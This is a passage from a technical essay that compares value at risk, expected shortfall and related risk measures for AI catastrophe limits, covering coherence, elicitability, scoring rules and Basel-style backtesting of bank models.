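VaR falls from one to zero as the systems become more likely to fail together, so a VaR limit would favour two products with the same flaw over two unrelated ones. ES rises instead, and when the systems always fail together it equals the sum of the separate figures, with no discount for diversification. Emmer and colleagues regard it as intuitive that a measure should reward diversification but give no credit for it when a common factor drives both losses.

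When a developer releases a second model, total ES rises from 0.6 to 1.004 even if the two systems are independent, so "diversification" is a misleading word for it. Investors diversify by spreading a fixed sum across more assets, and the AI equivalent is to spread a fixed amount of use across unrelated models. If each model handled half the work and its failure did half the damage, ES would fall from 0.6 to 0.502. This could help a company that relies on AI to run its warehouses, but it would not help against someone who wants to make a weapon and needs assistance from only one model.

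### Arguments against subadditivity

Some researchers reject subadditivity because combining businesses can create new risks. *Bigger is not Always Safer* argues that a bank merger can increase deposit insurance payouts and spread losses through loans between banks, and that a subadditive measure cannot account for these effects. AI systems can also interact, for example if one finds a security flaw and another exploits it. The joint loss is then larger than L₁ + L₂, but subadditivity only concerns the risk of that sum, not the extra loss. Whichever measure analysts use, they have to include the interaction in the loss distribution.

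Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, add that breaking up a bank may be a good thing, because one unit's losses then cannot bankrupt the others, whereas a subadditive rule encourages banks to merge until they are too big to fail. This argument is partly persuasive in finance, where a subsidiary can go bankrupt on its own, but a pathogen would spread beyond the subsidiary whose model helped to make it. Splitting an AI deployment reduces risk only if it physically limits the damage, for instance by giving each part separate access controls, and the improvement will then appear in the loss distribution.

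They also point out that the sum of separate risks can be too high to be useful. An investor who buys one call option and sells another on the same $100 stock might have a maximum loss of $5, while rules that treat the positions separately would require a margin of about $20. The ten AI systems' separate ES figures likewise add up to 6, although their joint ES is only 1.16. Someone who knows how the risks are related should calculate the joint figure directly. Without that knowledge, it is safer to overestimate the joint risk than to underestimate it.

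Kou and Peng propose median shortfall, which is the median loss in the tail, whereas ES is the mean. It equals VaR at the level (1 + α)/2, so 99% median shortfall is 99.5% VaR. Median shortfall is appealing partly because forecasts of it can be scored against outcomes. The same is true of the expectile, which Brehmer (2017) offers in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* as a measure that is also coherent.

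For rare catastrophes, median shortfall has the same defects as VaR. The model with the possible trillion-dollar catastrophe has a 99% median shortfall of zero. Median shortfall also violates subadditivity. If two independent systems each have a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, each has a median shortfall of zero, but the pair has a median shortfall of one.

Kou and Peng respond that such failures are rare in practice. A textbook counterexample disappears above the 98% level, and other researchers have proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for many heavy-tailed asset returns. Those results do not cover all-or-nothing catastrophes, which can break subadditivity at any level α below 100% if each has a probability just under 1 − α.

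Their pedestrian example is a harder case for ES. Walking down the street carries a tiny chance of death, so if death is an infinite loss, the ES is infinite and nobody should ever go out. But expected harm would be infinite too, so the problem is the assumption that death is an infinite loss. Median shortfall stays finite because it ignores sufficiently rare deaths. At the 99% level, it would ignore the deaths even on a street that killed one in 250 pedestrians every year.

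Very heavy tails pose a more serious problem. If losses follow a power law with an index of 0.65, as some estimates for cyber risk suggest, the VaR of two independent risks at a very high level is about 2^(1/0.65), or 2.9, times the VaR of one, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs. Diversification makes the tail worse in this case, and it would be wrong to require a measure that obscures this. ES does not obscure it, but ES is infinite for each risk alone, so the subadditivity inequality holds trivially and is of no use to a regulator.

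### Sensitivity to extreme data

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, object that coherent measures are too sensitive to individual data points. They examined the effect of adding one loss to 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at Société Générale, which had a 99% VaR of $8.9 million and an ES of $9.3 million. The worst 1% contains about ten scenarios, so a new loss of $20 million would raise ES by roughly (20 − 8.9)/10, or $1.1 million. A new loss of $1 billion would raise ES by about $99 million, while VaR would barely move in either case.

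They prove that the conflict is general. No weighted average of VaR at different levels, ES included, is both subadditive and robust in their sense when estimated directly from past data. They suggest averaging VaR over a range of levels that excludes the most extreme losses.

For AI, large losses matter most. Emmer and colleagues reply that in finance and insurance, large losses are "facts" and not measurement errors, and that insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. Their paper uses a different definition of robustness, which ES satisfies. Föllmer and Weber add that convex measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail, and describe an index on which ES has the highest possible robustness.

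VaR's advantage also depends on how it is estimated. Cont and colleagues found that if an analyst fits a normal distribution to the data, the sensitivity of both VaR and ES to a new loss grows with the square of that loss. Kou and Peng found that switching from a normal model to a heavier-tailed one for a $1 million portfolio of S&P 500 stocks raised the 99% ES by 18.3% and median shortfall by 13.5%, so ES was only modestly more sensitive. When the loss distribution is a short list of scenarios, VaR's sudden jumps can make it far less stable than ES.

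The comparison changes again when people try to meet a limit. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, studied an investor who chooses the position with the lowest measured risk under a slightly wrong model. With VaR, the best choice is to concentrate all the tail risk in an event too unlikely to affect the measure. If that event is a little more likely than the model implies, the true VaR is much higher than the investor thought, whereas ES hardly changes. An AI developer's position seems closer to this investor's, because the developer will know the limit while designing the safeguards.

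### Whether a measure can be too subadditive

Subadditivity lets a regulator require less capital from a combined firm than from its parts, and the reduction can be too large. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* (Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, 2008) shows that the risk of a shortfall can increase after a merger for this reason. If the two AI systems belonged to separate firms with reserves equal to their ES, the firms would hold enough capital between them to cover 1.2 catastrophes. A merged firm would hold enough for only 1.004, so if both systems failed, the unpaid losses would rise from 0.8 to 0.996 of a catastrophe. But the merged firm could cover a single catastrophe in full, which neither separate firm could do, and a single catastrophe is far more likely than two. Dhaene and colleagues propose adding a condition to subadditivity, and find that VaR satisfies it at a particular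 confidence level.

Reserves are irrelevant to most catastrophic harm, but the discount ES gives to combined risks still matters. Going from one system to ten raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.6% to 5.8%, while the joint 99% ES only rises from 0.6 to 1.16. Once every outcome in the worst 1% includes at least one catastrophe, ES responds mainly to the chance of two or more. A limit of 1.2 on the whole industry would therefore allow all ten systems. Adding a limit on expected harm would close this gap, because expected harm gives no discount and rises tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06 catastrophes a year.

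### Coherent measures of wrong estimates

Coherence is a property of the formula and does not make the probabilities accurate. Kou and Peng raise this objection to the subadditive bound, which holds for the true risks but may not hold for estimates. If analysts put each system's chance of catastrophe at 0.06% when it was 0.6%, they would report an ES of 0.06 for each. The sum, 0.12, would be far below the true joint ES of 1.004.

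Coherent measures allow for such errors only partly. Föllmer and Weber explain that, under mild conditions, every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss across some set of probability models. For 99% ES, the set includes every model that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the analysts believe, so a 0.6% chance of catastrophe can become 60%, which gives the ES of 0.6. But because this margin is a multiple of the analysts' own figures, it shrinks with them. If they never thought of a particular catastrophe, they gave it a probability of zero, and it stays at zero in every model in the set.

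## Elicitability: whether a forecast of the measure can be scored

Suppose two teams estimate the yearly harm from the same AI system, and one team's expected shortfall (ES) is twice the other's. Coherence does not help to decide between them, so someone has to compare both estimates with the harm that occurs, using a penalty that is lowest, on average, for a team that reports the true value. Such penalties exist for expected harm, VaR and the expectile, but not for ES on its own.

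A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when the loss turns out to be y. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function consistent for a measure if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true value, whatever the loss distribution:

E[S(true value, L)] ≤ E[S(x, L)], for every forecast x

A scoring function gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. It is strictly consistent for a measure if the measure's true value has a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. A measure is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. A judge can then average each forecaster's penalties over many periods and prefer the forecaster with the lowest average.

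### Matching the score to the measure

If a loss, in millions of dollars, is 0 with probability 80%, 10 with probability 15% and 100 with probability 5%, its mean is 6.5. The squared error, (x − y)², is consistent for the mean, because its expected value is the variance of the loss plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. Here the expected squared error is 472.75 for a forecast of 6.5, 485 for a forecast of 10 and 515 for a forecast of 0.

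For VaR, the usual choice is the quantile score, also called the pinball score:

S(x, y) = (1 − α)(x − y) if y ≤ x, and α(y − x) if y > x

At α = 0.9, the penalty for each dollar of underestimation is nine times the penalty for a dollar of overestimation. The 90% VaR in the example is 10, and the expected penalty for that forecast is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 90 = 4.85. It is 5.85 for a forecast of 0 and 5.35 for a forecast of 20. If the largest loss were 1,000 instead of 100, all three penalties would rise by 40.5 and 10 would still be the best forecast, as it should be, because VaR does not depend on the size of the worst losses.

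A score that doesn't match the measure being forecast can rank a bad forecaster above a good one. The absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome, is consistent for the median, which is 0 in the example. Its expected value is 6.5 for a forecast of 0 and 10.4 for a forecast of 6.5, the true expected harm. Someone who used it to judge estimates of expected harm would prefer a forecaster who predicted no harm to one who predicted the correct value.

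Gneiting demonstrated the problem with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and always forecast the true mean, a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast.

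| Measure | Elicitable | A suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | Yes | (x − 1)² if the loss reaches the stated amount, x² if it does not |
| Expected harm | Yes | (x − y)² |
| VaR | Yes | The pinball score |
| Expectile at level τ | Yes | τ(x − y)² if y > x, (1 − τ)(x − y)² if y ≤ x |
| ES | No | None on its own |

For these scores to work, VaR must have a single possible value, and the squared scores need losses with a finite variance. Other scores for the mean and the expectile need only a finite mean. VaR is elicitable even when the mean loss is infinite, because a judge can apply a bounded increasing function to both the forecast and the loss before computing the pinball score.

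### Why expected shortfall has no score of its own

If two loss distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, every mixture of them must have that value too. In a mixture, a possibly biased coin toss determines which distribution the loss comes from. Statisticians call this property of the measure convex level sets, and Gneiting traces it to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that S is strictly consistent, that both distributions have the value t, and that the mixture uses the first distribution with probability p. The expected penalty for any forecast x under the mixture is

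p × (expected penalty under the first distribution) + (1 − p) × (expected penalty under the second)

Forecasting t minimises both terms, so it also minimises their total. Since S is strictly consistent, only the true value for the mixture minimises that total, so t must be that value.

ES does not have this property. Set α at 0.5, so that ES is the average loss in the worse half of outcomes, and compare two distributions:

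- A certain loss of 1 has an ES of 1.
- A loss of 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise 0, also has an ES of 1, because the worse half of outcomes consists equally of 2s and 0s.

An equal mixture gives a loss of 2 with probability 1/8, a loss of 1 with probability 1/2 and no loss with probability 3/8. The worse half of outcomes now consists of the 1/8 with a loss of 2 and another 3/8 with a loss of 1:

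ES = (1/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.25

If ES had a strictly consistent score, a forecast of 1 would have a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 1.25 under each distribution, and therefore under the mixture. But 1.25 is correct for the mixture, so it would also need the lower expected penalty there, which is a contradiction.

The same thing happens at the levels regulators use. An AI model that contributes to exactly $1 billion of fraud every year has a 99% ES of $1 billion, and so does a model with a 0.5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a 99% ES of $1.25 billion.

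Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, credits Weber with finding in 2006 that ES lacks convex level sets, and Gneiting with showing that it is not elicitable. Gneiting's theorem applies to any class of distributions that includes all distributions with finitely many outcomes, the form that a list of AI scenarios takes.

Suppose one expert on a panel forecasts the certain loss from the counterexample and another forecasts the occasional one. Both report an ES of 1, so the average of their reports is also 1, but averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives an ES of 1.25. The ES of the averaged distribution is always at least as high as the average of the experts' ES figures. A panel that wants to reflect its members' disagreement should therefore combine their probabilities before calculating ES.

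### Scoring expected shortfall together with value at risk

Some measures that have no score of their own, such as the variance, can still be part of a pair that does. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives the mean and the average squared value as an example of two quantities that a single score can elicit. The variance is the average squared value minus the square of the mean, so it can be calculated from these two.

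ES is harder, and Ziegel left open whether it is jointly elicitable with VaR. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that it is, under mild conditions, in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. Their result refuted a conjecture that a pair of measures is generally jointly elicitable only when, like the mean and variance, it is a rearrangement of measures that are elicitable separately.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, set out a whole family of joint scores. After removing constants, one member of the family, for a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast e, is:

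S(v, e, y) = [v + max(y − v, 0) / (1 − α)] / e + ln e

The part in square brackets comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so its expected value is lowest when v is the VaR, and that lowest value is the ES. That leaves ES/e + ln e, which is lowest when e is the true ES. Changing the currency or the unit adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so it does not affect the ranking.

In the example with losses of 0, 10 and 100, the 90% VaR is 10 and the 90% ES is 55. The true pair has the lowest expected score:

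| VaR forecast | ES forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 70 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.23 |
| 0 | 55 | 5.19 |
| 0 | 65 | 5.17 |

But the score ranks pairs of VaR and ES forecasts, so a team with a better ES forecast can still score worse. A team that reports the correct ES of 55 with a VaR of 0 scores worse than a team that reports the correct VaR with an ES of 70. A team that reports a VaR of 0 even improves its expected score by raising its ES from 55 to 65.

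Different consistent scores can also rank imperfect forecasters differently. Nolde and Ziegel report that in other researchers' data, one set of forecasts almost never beat another under every consistent score. The people running a comparison should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards may determine which forecaster wins.

Emmer and colleagues suggest scoring ES in two steps, which they call conditional elicitability. The forecaster first estimates VaR, which can be assessed with the pinball score. Holding that VaR fixed, ES is the mean of the losses at or above it, and squared error is a suitable score for a mean. This is easier to explain than a joint score, and it shows whether the VaR or the ES estimate went wrong.

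The proof covers only continuous distributions. With a short list of scenarios, the second step can give the wrong target. For the model with a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, it would give a hundredth of the true 99% ES. The two-step method also makes rival teams hard to compare, because teams with different VaR forecasts would be scored on different sets of years in the second step.

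Elicitability matters for comparing forecasters. But Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree with earlier researchers that it is irrelevant to testing whether one forecaster's figures are correct.

### The expectile theorem

A regulator who wants a single coherent number that can be scored on its own has few options. Ziegel proved that expectiles with τ of at least one half, which include the mean, are the only measures that are coherent, elicitable and law-invariant. A law-invariant measure depends only on the loss distribution, so two systems with the same distribution have the same risk. The theorem assumes that losses are bounded and that the measure is defined for every distribution with two possible outcomes. It rules out ES and every weighted average of ES at different levels, except the mean.

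Requiring elicitability rules out ES even when the measure need not be coherent. Nolde and Ziegel describe a result by Bellini and Bignozzi (2015) for measures that need only satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance. Under weak further conditions, any such measure that is elicitable must be a shortfall risk measure, which is the smallest reserve that keeps the average of some increasing function of the uncovered loss within a limit. VaR and the expectile are shortfall risk measures, but ES is not.

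The expectile's main drawback is that few people would understand it. A regulator can tell the public that ES is the average harm in the worst 1% of years, but the expectile has no comparably short description. The choice of τ is also unintuitive. Nolde and Ziegel use 0.99855 because, for normally distributed losses, it gives a figure similar to a 99% VaR or a 97.5% ES. For the lopsided distributions typical of AI catastrophes, the three figures could differ widely.

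Expectiles can also show a diversification benefit where none exists. Suppose that two AI systems share a flaw. Each year, there is a 0.5% chance that it appears in a mild form, which causes one catastrophe through the first system only, and a 0.1% chance that it appears in a severe form, which causes one through each system. The 99% ES is 0.6 catastrophes for the first system, 0.1 for the second and 0.7 for both together, so the joint ES equals the sum. The 99% expectiles for the two systems are 0.374 and 0.090, which add up to 0.464, but the joint expectile is 0.436.

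Emmer and colleagues warn about this weakness and conclude that there is not enough evidence to replace ES with expectiles everywhere. The case seems weaker still for AI, because people outside the field must be able to understand a public limit, and a joint score already makes it possible to compare ES forecasts.

### When every loss is rare

Whether a measure is elicitable depends on which loss distributions are possible. Brehmer illustrates this with the variance, which is not elicitable in general but is if every possible distribution has a mean of zero. The variance is then the mean of the squared value.

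Something similar happens to ES when the chance of any loss is no more than 1 − α, because ES is then expected harm divided by 1 − α. Gneiting gives a theorem that a one-to-one rescaling of an elicitable measure is also elicitable. To score an ES forecast x, a judge converts it back to a mean and applies squared error:

S(x, y) = ((1 − α)x − y)²

The counterexample does not apply here because it uses a distribution with frequent losses. If two distributions each have at most a 1% chance of any loss, so does every mixture of them, and the 99% ES of the mixture is the weighted average of their 99% ES values. Ziegel's theorem does not apply either, because it assumes that the measure is also defined for distributions with frequent losses.

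So if L covers only catastrophes, the obstacle to scoring ES forecasts for AI is missing data, not non-elicitability. The running example has a 0.4% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion one. Suppose one analyst reports the true 99% ES of $100.4 billion and a second reports zero. With losses measured in billions of dollars, the first analyst's penalty is 1.008 in a year without a catastrophe, and the second's is 0. In a year with a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the first analyst's penalty is about 2,007 lower than the second's.

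The honest analyst scores better on average, as the theory implies, but worse in 99.5% of years. A century has about a 90% chance of passing without the trillion-dollar catastrophe, and the analyst who reported zero would then almost certainly have the better record.

### Paying for honest estimates

A consistent score can also serve as a payment rule. Brehmer explains that if lower scores earn higher rewards, forecasters maximise their expected reward by reporting the value of the measure implied by their own beliefs. For example, a regulator could pay each expert a fixed fee minus a multiple of the score. An expert who cared only about expected income would then have no reason to overstate or understate the estimate.

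The experts need to know which measure they are estimating. Gneiting argues that whoever commissions a forecast should disclose the scoring function beforehand or name the measure, because people asked only for their "best prediction" may report different measures. In the running example, an expert could honestly answer with the mean, $1.004 billion, or the median, zero.

Payment rules also work poorly when harm is rare and very large. Few experts could pay a penalty proportional to a trillion-dollar error, so any real contract would cap the penalty. If every catastrophe cost experts their whole fee regardless of their forecast, their estimates would affect their pay only in years without a catastrophe, and they would earn the most by reporting an estimate of zero.

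Judging forecasters only after disasters would instead encourage them to exaggerate. Gneiting proves that if a judge gives some outcomes more weight than others, the best forecast becomes the one for a distribution reweighted in the same way. In the running example, if an inquiry applied squared error only to years with a catastrophe, the best report of expected harm would be $200.8 billion, the mean given that a catastrophe happens, rather than the true $1.004 billion. A forecaster praised by an inquiry for foreseeing a disaster may therefore have been exaggerating the expected harm.

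Developers have another reason to misreport, since a low estimate may let them release a model. Suppose the limit on expected harm is $1 billion and the true figure is $1.004 billion. Reporting exactly $1 billion would raise the average squared error by 0.000016, from about 999. No realistic payment seems large enough to make that difference outweigh the revenue from a release. Scored payments therefore seem better suited to independent experts than to developers who must meet a limit.

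However, independent experts would need good access to a developer's internal tests. Nolde and Ziegel cite a result that, under a consistent score, an ideal forecaster who has all of a rival's information and more will do at least as well as the rival on average. An outsider who has not seen the internal tests may score worse than the developer's own analysts, even with better methods.

Ziegel suggests avoiding the problem with ES by asking for the whole loss distribution. A judge can compare distributions using a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe. Some of these rules give extra weight to the tail. Anyone can then calculate ES at any level from the published distribution, and it no longer matters that ES has no score of its own. Developers would have to report more than a single figure, but they already need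 a loss distribution to calculate ES.

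## How banks backtest value at risk and expected shortfall

Scores compare one forecaster with another, but a bank supervisor usually has only the bank's own forecasts and needs to know whether they are too low. A bank makes a forecast every trading day and learns the result a day later, so a year gives the supervisor about 250 forecasts and outcomes. Even with that much data, the standard test misses many bad models.

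### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital, introduced its VaR backtest in 1996. It works as follows:

1. Each day, the bank forecasts the 99% VaR of its trading losses over the next day.
2. The bank compares the next day's loss with the forecast, and any loss above the VaR is an exception.
3. After 250 trading days, the bank adds up the exceptions.
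4. The supervisor compares the total with what a correct model would produce.

If the model is correct, every day has a 1% chance of an exception, whatever happened before. The number of exceptions X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The average number of exceptions is 2.5. Nolde and Ziegel point out that for one-day forecasts this requires almost no assumptions about the losses, so a supervisor can run the test without knowing how the bank's portfolio behaves.

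The Basel Committee divides the possible totals into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The binomial formula gives the chance of landing in each:

| True chance of an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
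| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

About 11% of correct models therefore fall outside the green zone, while 44% of models with a 2% exception rate, twice the permitted rate, stay inside it. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at four exceptions, the test would miss 26% of the models with a 2% rate but flag 24% of the correct ones.

More data reduces both errors. Over 1,000 trading days, a supervisor who flagged models with 15 or more exceptions would flag about 8% of correct models and miss about 10% of models with a true exception rate of 2%. But collecting that much data takes about four years, and the bank will probably have changed its model and portfolio by then.

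The zones affect how much capital a bank needs. Under the Basel Committee's 2019 market-risk standard, a bank in the green zone multiplies the main part of its modelled capital requirement by 1.5. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and reaches 2 at ten, so it is only a third higher in the red zone than in the green zone.

### Exceptions in clusters

A bank with four exceptions in a year is in the green zone even if all four happened in the same week. Clustered exceptions suggest that the bank's VaR didn't rise when markets became turbulent. They are also more dangerous than exceptions spread over the year, because the bank has no time to rebuild its capital between losses.

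*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) describes several tests for this problem. In 1995, Paul Kupiec proposed looking at the gaps between exceptions. In 1998, Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another one. It compares how well the record fits a model in which the chance of an exception is the same every day with how well it fits one in which the chance depends on whether the previous day had an exception.

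Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days. If they fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year, the chance of an exception is 3 in 4 after a day with an exception and 1 in 245 after a day without one. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model where the chance of an exception depends on whether the previous day had one and a model where it doesn't. The statistic is 23.5 for the four consecutive exceptions, but it would be 0.1 if no two were adjacent. A value above 3.84 counts as evidence of clustering at the 5% level, although that cut-off is only approximate with so few exceptions.

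Banks often just look at a chart of the exceptions. Acerbi and Székely report in *Backtesting expected shortfall* (2014) that the industry prefers this to formal tests because it gives more insight.

### Capital on expected shortfall, tests on value at risk

In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed to base capital requirements on ES instead of VaR but to keep backtesting VaR. Under the 2019 standard, a bank that uses its own models calculates capital from 97.5% ES, adjusted to a period of financial stress, and its supervisor counts exceptions to one-day VaR.

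The bank as a whole faces the three-zone test at the 99% level, and each trading desk has its own limits. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within twelve months, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. These limits are loose. A desk that had exceptions at the 99% level on 5% of days, five times the intended rate, would have about an even chance of staying within the limit of 12.

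Desks must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether the risk model includes the things that actually move the desk's profits. The bank revalues the previous day's positions at the new market prices, using its full pricing systems, and compares the result with the profit or loss that the risk model gives for the same day. Two statistics summarise a year of these comparisons:

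- The rank correlation between the two series. A desk needs at least 0.80 for the green zone, and below 0.70 it is in the red zone.
- The largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The green zone allows at most 0.09, and above 0.12 the desk is in the red zone.

A desk in the red zone on either statistic has to use the standardised approach. Unlike an exception count, this test uses data from every ordinary trading day, so it can reveal a poor model before a large loss occurs.

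Neither test checks ES itself. The Basel Committee chose the 97.5% level because it makes ES about equal to 99% VaR when losses follow a normal distribution. Kratz and colleagues compare a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1. At the 97.5% level, the normal distribution has a VaR of 1.96 and an ES of 2.34, while the t distribution has a lower VaR, 1.84, and a higher ES, 2.91. A bank that assumed normal losses when the t distribution was correct would understate its ES by about 20%, but it would have fewer exceptions at 97.5% than expected. The 99% VaR is higher under the t distribution, at 2.62 instead of 2.33, so the test at that level has some chance of detecting the error.

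The ES that determines capital would be difficult to test in any case. It combines horizons of different lengths, because some positions take longer to sell than others. In an introduction printed with Acerbi and Székely's article, Acerbi warned that this breaks the assumption of independent observations that backtests of both VaR and ES rely on. The ES is also adjusted for stress, and a year of calm markets can't show whether a bank has correctly estimated its losses in a crisis.

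The new rules have not yet taken effect for many large banks. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the market-risk part for the second time, to January 1, 2027. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and issued a new proposal in March 2026.

### The dispute over elicitability

When the Basel Committee chose ES, some bankers objected that nobody could test it. Gary Dunn of Morgan Stanley told *Risk* magazine in 2014 that ES "is not elicitable, which means you can't back-test it". A month later the magazine published Acerbi and Székely's reply.

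They argue that elicitability helps a bank choose between models of the same portfolio, but that a supervisor has to judge each bank's model on its own. VaR is elicitable, but the Basel backtest doesn't use this property. It counts exceptions, which works because each day either has an exception or doesn't, with a known probability. Variance, like expected shortfall, is not elicitable, but it is still considered testable.

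This is right about testing a single model, and it is compatible with Gneiting's result. Gneiting complained in *Risk* that there was no easy way to check whether a bank's model was better than a simplistic one, which is a question about comparing models. The joint score for VaR and ES has since provided a way to compare models too.

Nolde and Ziegel separate the two tasks. A traditional backtest starts from the hypothesis that the forecasts are correct and looks for evidence against it. A comparative backtest scores the bank's model against a standard one on the same days. They describe a three-zone scheme for the second kind:

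- Green: the data show that the bank's model predicts better than the standard model.
- Red: the data show that it predicts worse.
- Yellow: the data do not settle the matter.

A bank passes the traditional test unless the data count clearly against it, so a bad model is more likely to pass when the record is short. The comparative scheme puts the burden of proof on the bank, which reaches the green zone only with clear evidence in its favour and will usually be in the yellow zone if its record is short.

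Comparison also detects useless forecasts that have the right number of exceptions. Suppose a bank ignores its portfolio and draws its VaR at random each day, reporting an impossibly high figure with probability 99% and an impossibly low one with probability 1%. Its exceptions will fall on about 1% of days, without clustering, so it will pass both traditional tests as often as a perfect forecaster, but its average pinball score will be terrible. Less extreme cases occur by accident. In a simulation of 5,000 days, Nolde and Ziegel found that some models with the wrong loss distribution still had almost exactly the expected number of exceptions.

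A comparative backtest shows only whether a model is better than the alternative, so a model that understates the risk can still reach the green zone if the alternative understates it more.

### A direct test of expected shortfall

Acerbi and Székely propose three tests of ES. The simplest to apply adds up the losses on exception days and compares the total with what the ES forecasts imply. In terms of losses, with T days and an indicator I that is 1 on days when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast and 0 otherwise, the statistic is:

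Z = 1 − (1 / (T(1 − α))) × sum of (L × I / ES)

If the forecasts are correct, Z is zero on average. It becomes negative when exceptions are too frequent, too large or both.

For 250 days and α = 0.975, T(1 − α) is 6.25. Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of $10 million every day. It should have about 6.25 exceptions averaging $10 million, or $62.5 million in total. If it has nine exceptions averaging $12 million, the total is $108 million and Z is 1 − 108/62.5 = −0.73.

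Acerbi and Székely found that a correct model scores below −0.7 about 5% of the time, so this bank would fail a test at the 5% level. The cut-off hardly depends on the shape of the loss distribution. It moves only to −0.82 for a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. So each day a bank needs to record only its ES forecast and, if there was an exception, the size of the loss.

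They then simulated 250-day records to compare this test with counting exceptions to 99% VaR. When true losses were 14% larger than forecast but had the same nearly normal shape, the ES test detected the problem 47% of the time and the exception count detected it 39% of the time. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

The advantage disappeared when the forecaster had the right variance but the wrong tail. In one such case, the true ES was 23% higher than forecast, and each test caught the error only about 12% of the time. Another of their tests, which uses the whole forecast distribution, caught it 49% of the time. A supervisor would need each day's full forecast distribution to run that test, which is one more reason to ask forecasters for a distribution rather than a single figure.

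Their remaining test measures only the average size of the exceptions, not their number. It is meant for banks that have already passed a VaR test. When the VaR forecast was correct but the true ES was 62% higher than forecast, this test detected the error 92% of the time, compared with 34% for counting exceptions at 99%.

### Why the tests need a value-at-risk forecast

The first and last of these tests use the VaR forecast to decide which days count, so an error in VaR can affect the ES result. Acerbi and Székely later proposed formally defining a measure as backtestable if it has a test function that depends only on the forecast and the loss, averages zero when the forecast is exact, and either always rises or always falls as the forecast increases. ES does not meet this definition because any test function for it also needs the VaR.

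The dependence is mild, though. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for ES, v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/(1 − α), is lowest when v is the true VaR, so an error in v can only raise the result, and a small error raises it very little. For normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1, the 97.5% VaR is 1.96 and the formula gives the true ES, 2.338. If a bank reports a VaR of 1.80, which is 8% too low, the formula gives 2.371, which is 1.4% too high.

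A test based on this formula therefore makes a correct ES forecast look slightly too low when the VaR is wrong. On average, it never makes an ES forecast that is too low look adequate. This bias is safer for a supervisor, but it can be unfair to a bank with a good ES estimate and a poor VaR estimate.

### Testing several levels at once

A supervisor can also test ES indirectly by counting VaR exceptions at several levels. Kratz and colleagues use an approximation by Emmer and colleagues, in which 97.5% ES is roughly the average of VaR at the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% levels. If all four VaR forecasts are reliable, the ES forecast should be too.

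Each day's loss falls into one of five bands: below the lowest VaR, between two neighbouring VaRs or above the highest. If the model is correct, 97.5% of days should fall in the first band and 0.625% in each of the other four, which is about 1.6 days per upper band in a year of 250 days. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes, and the supervisor tests whether the observed counts are too far from the expected ones.

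The table shows how often three tests detected a forecaster who assumed normal losses when the true losses followed the Student's t with three degrees of freedom:

| Days | Exceptions at 99% only | Four levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 13.5% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| 500 | 16.2% | 22.4% | 58.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.3% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 90.5% | 99.4% |

The eight-level column uses a likelihood-ratio test, which is more powerful but has a slightly higher false-alarm rate at 250 days (6.5%, against 4% to 5% for the others). With a year of data, every test in the table catches this error less than half the time, even though the bank is understating its ES by a fifth. With four years, the multinomial tests are far better at catching it than a simple count.

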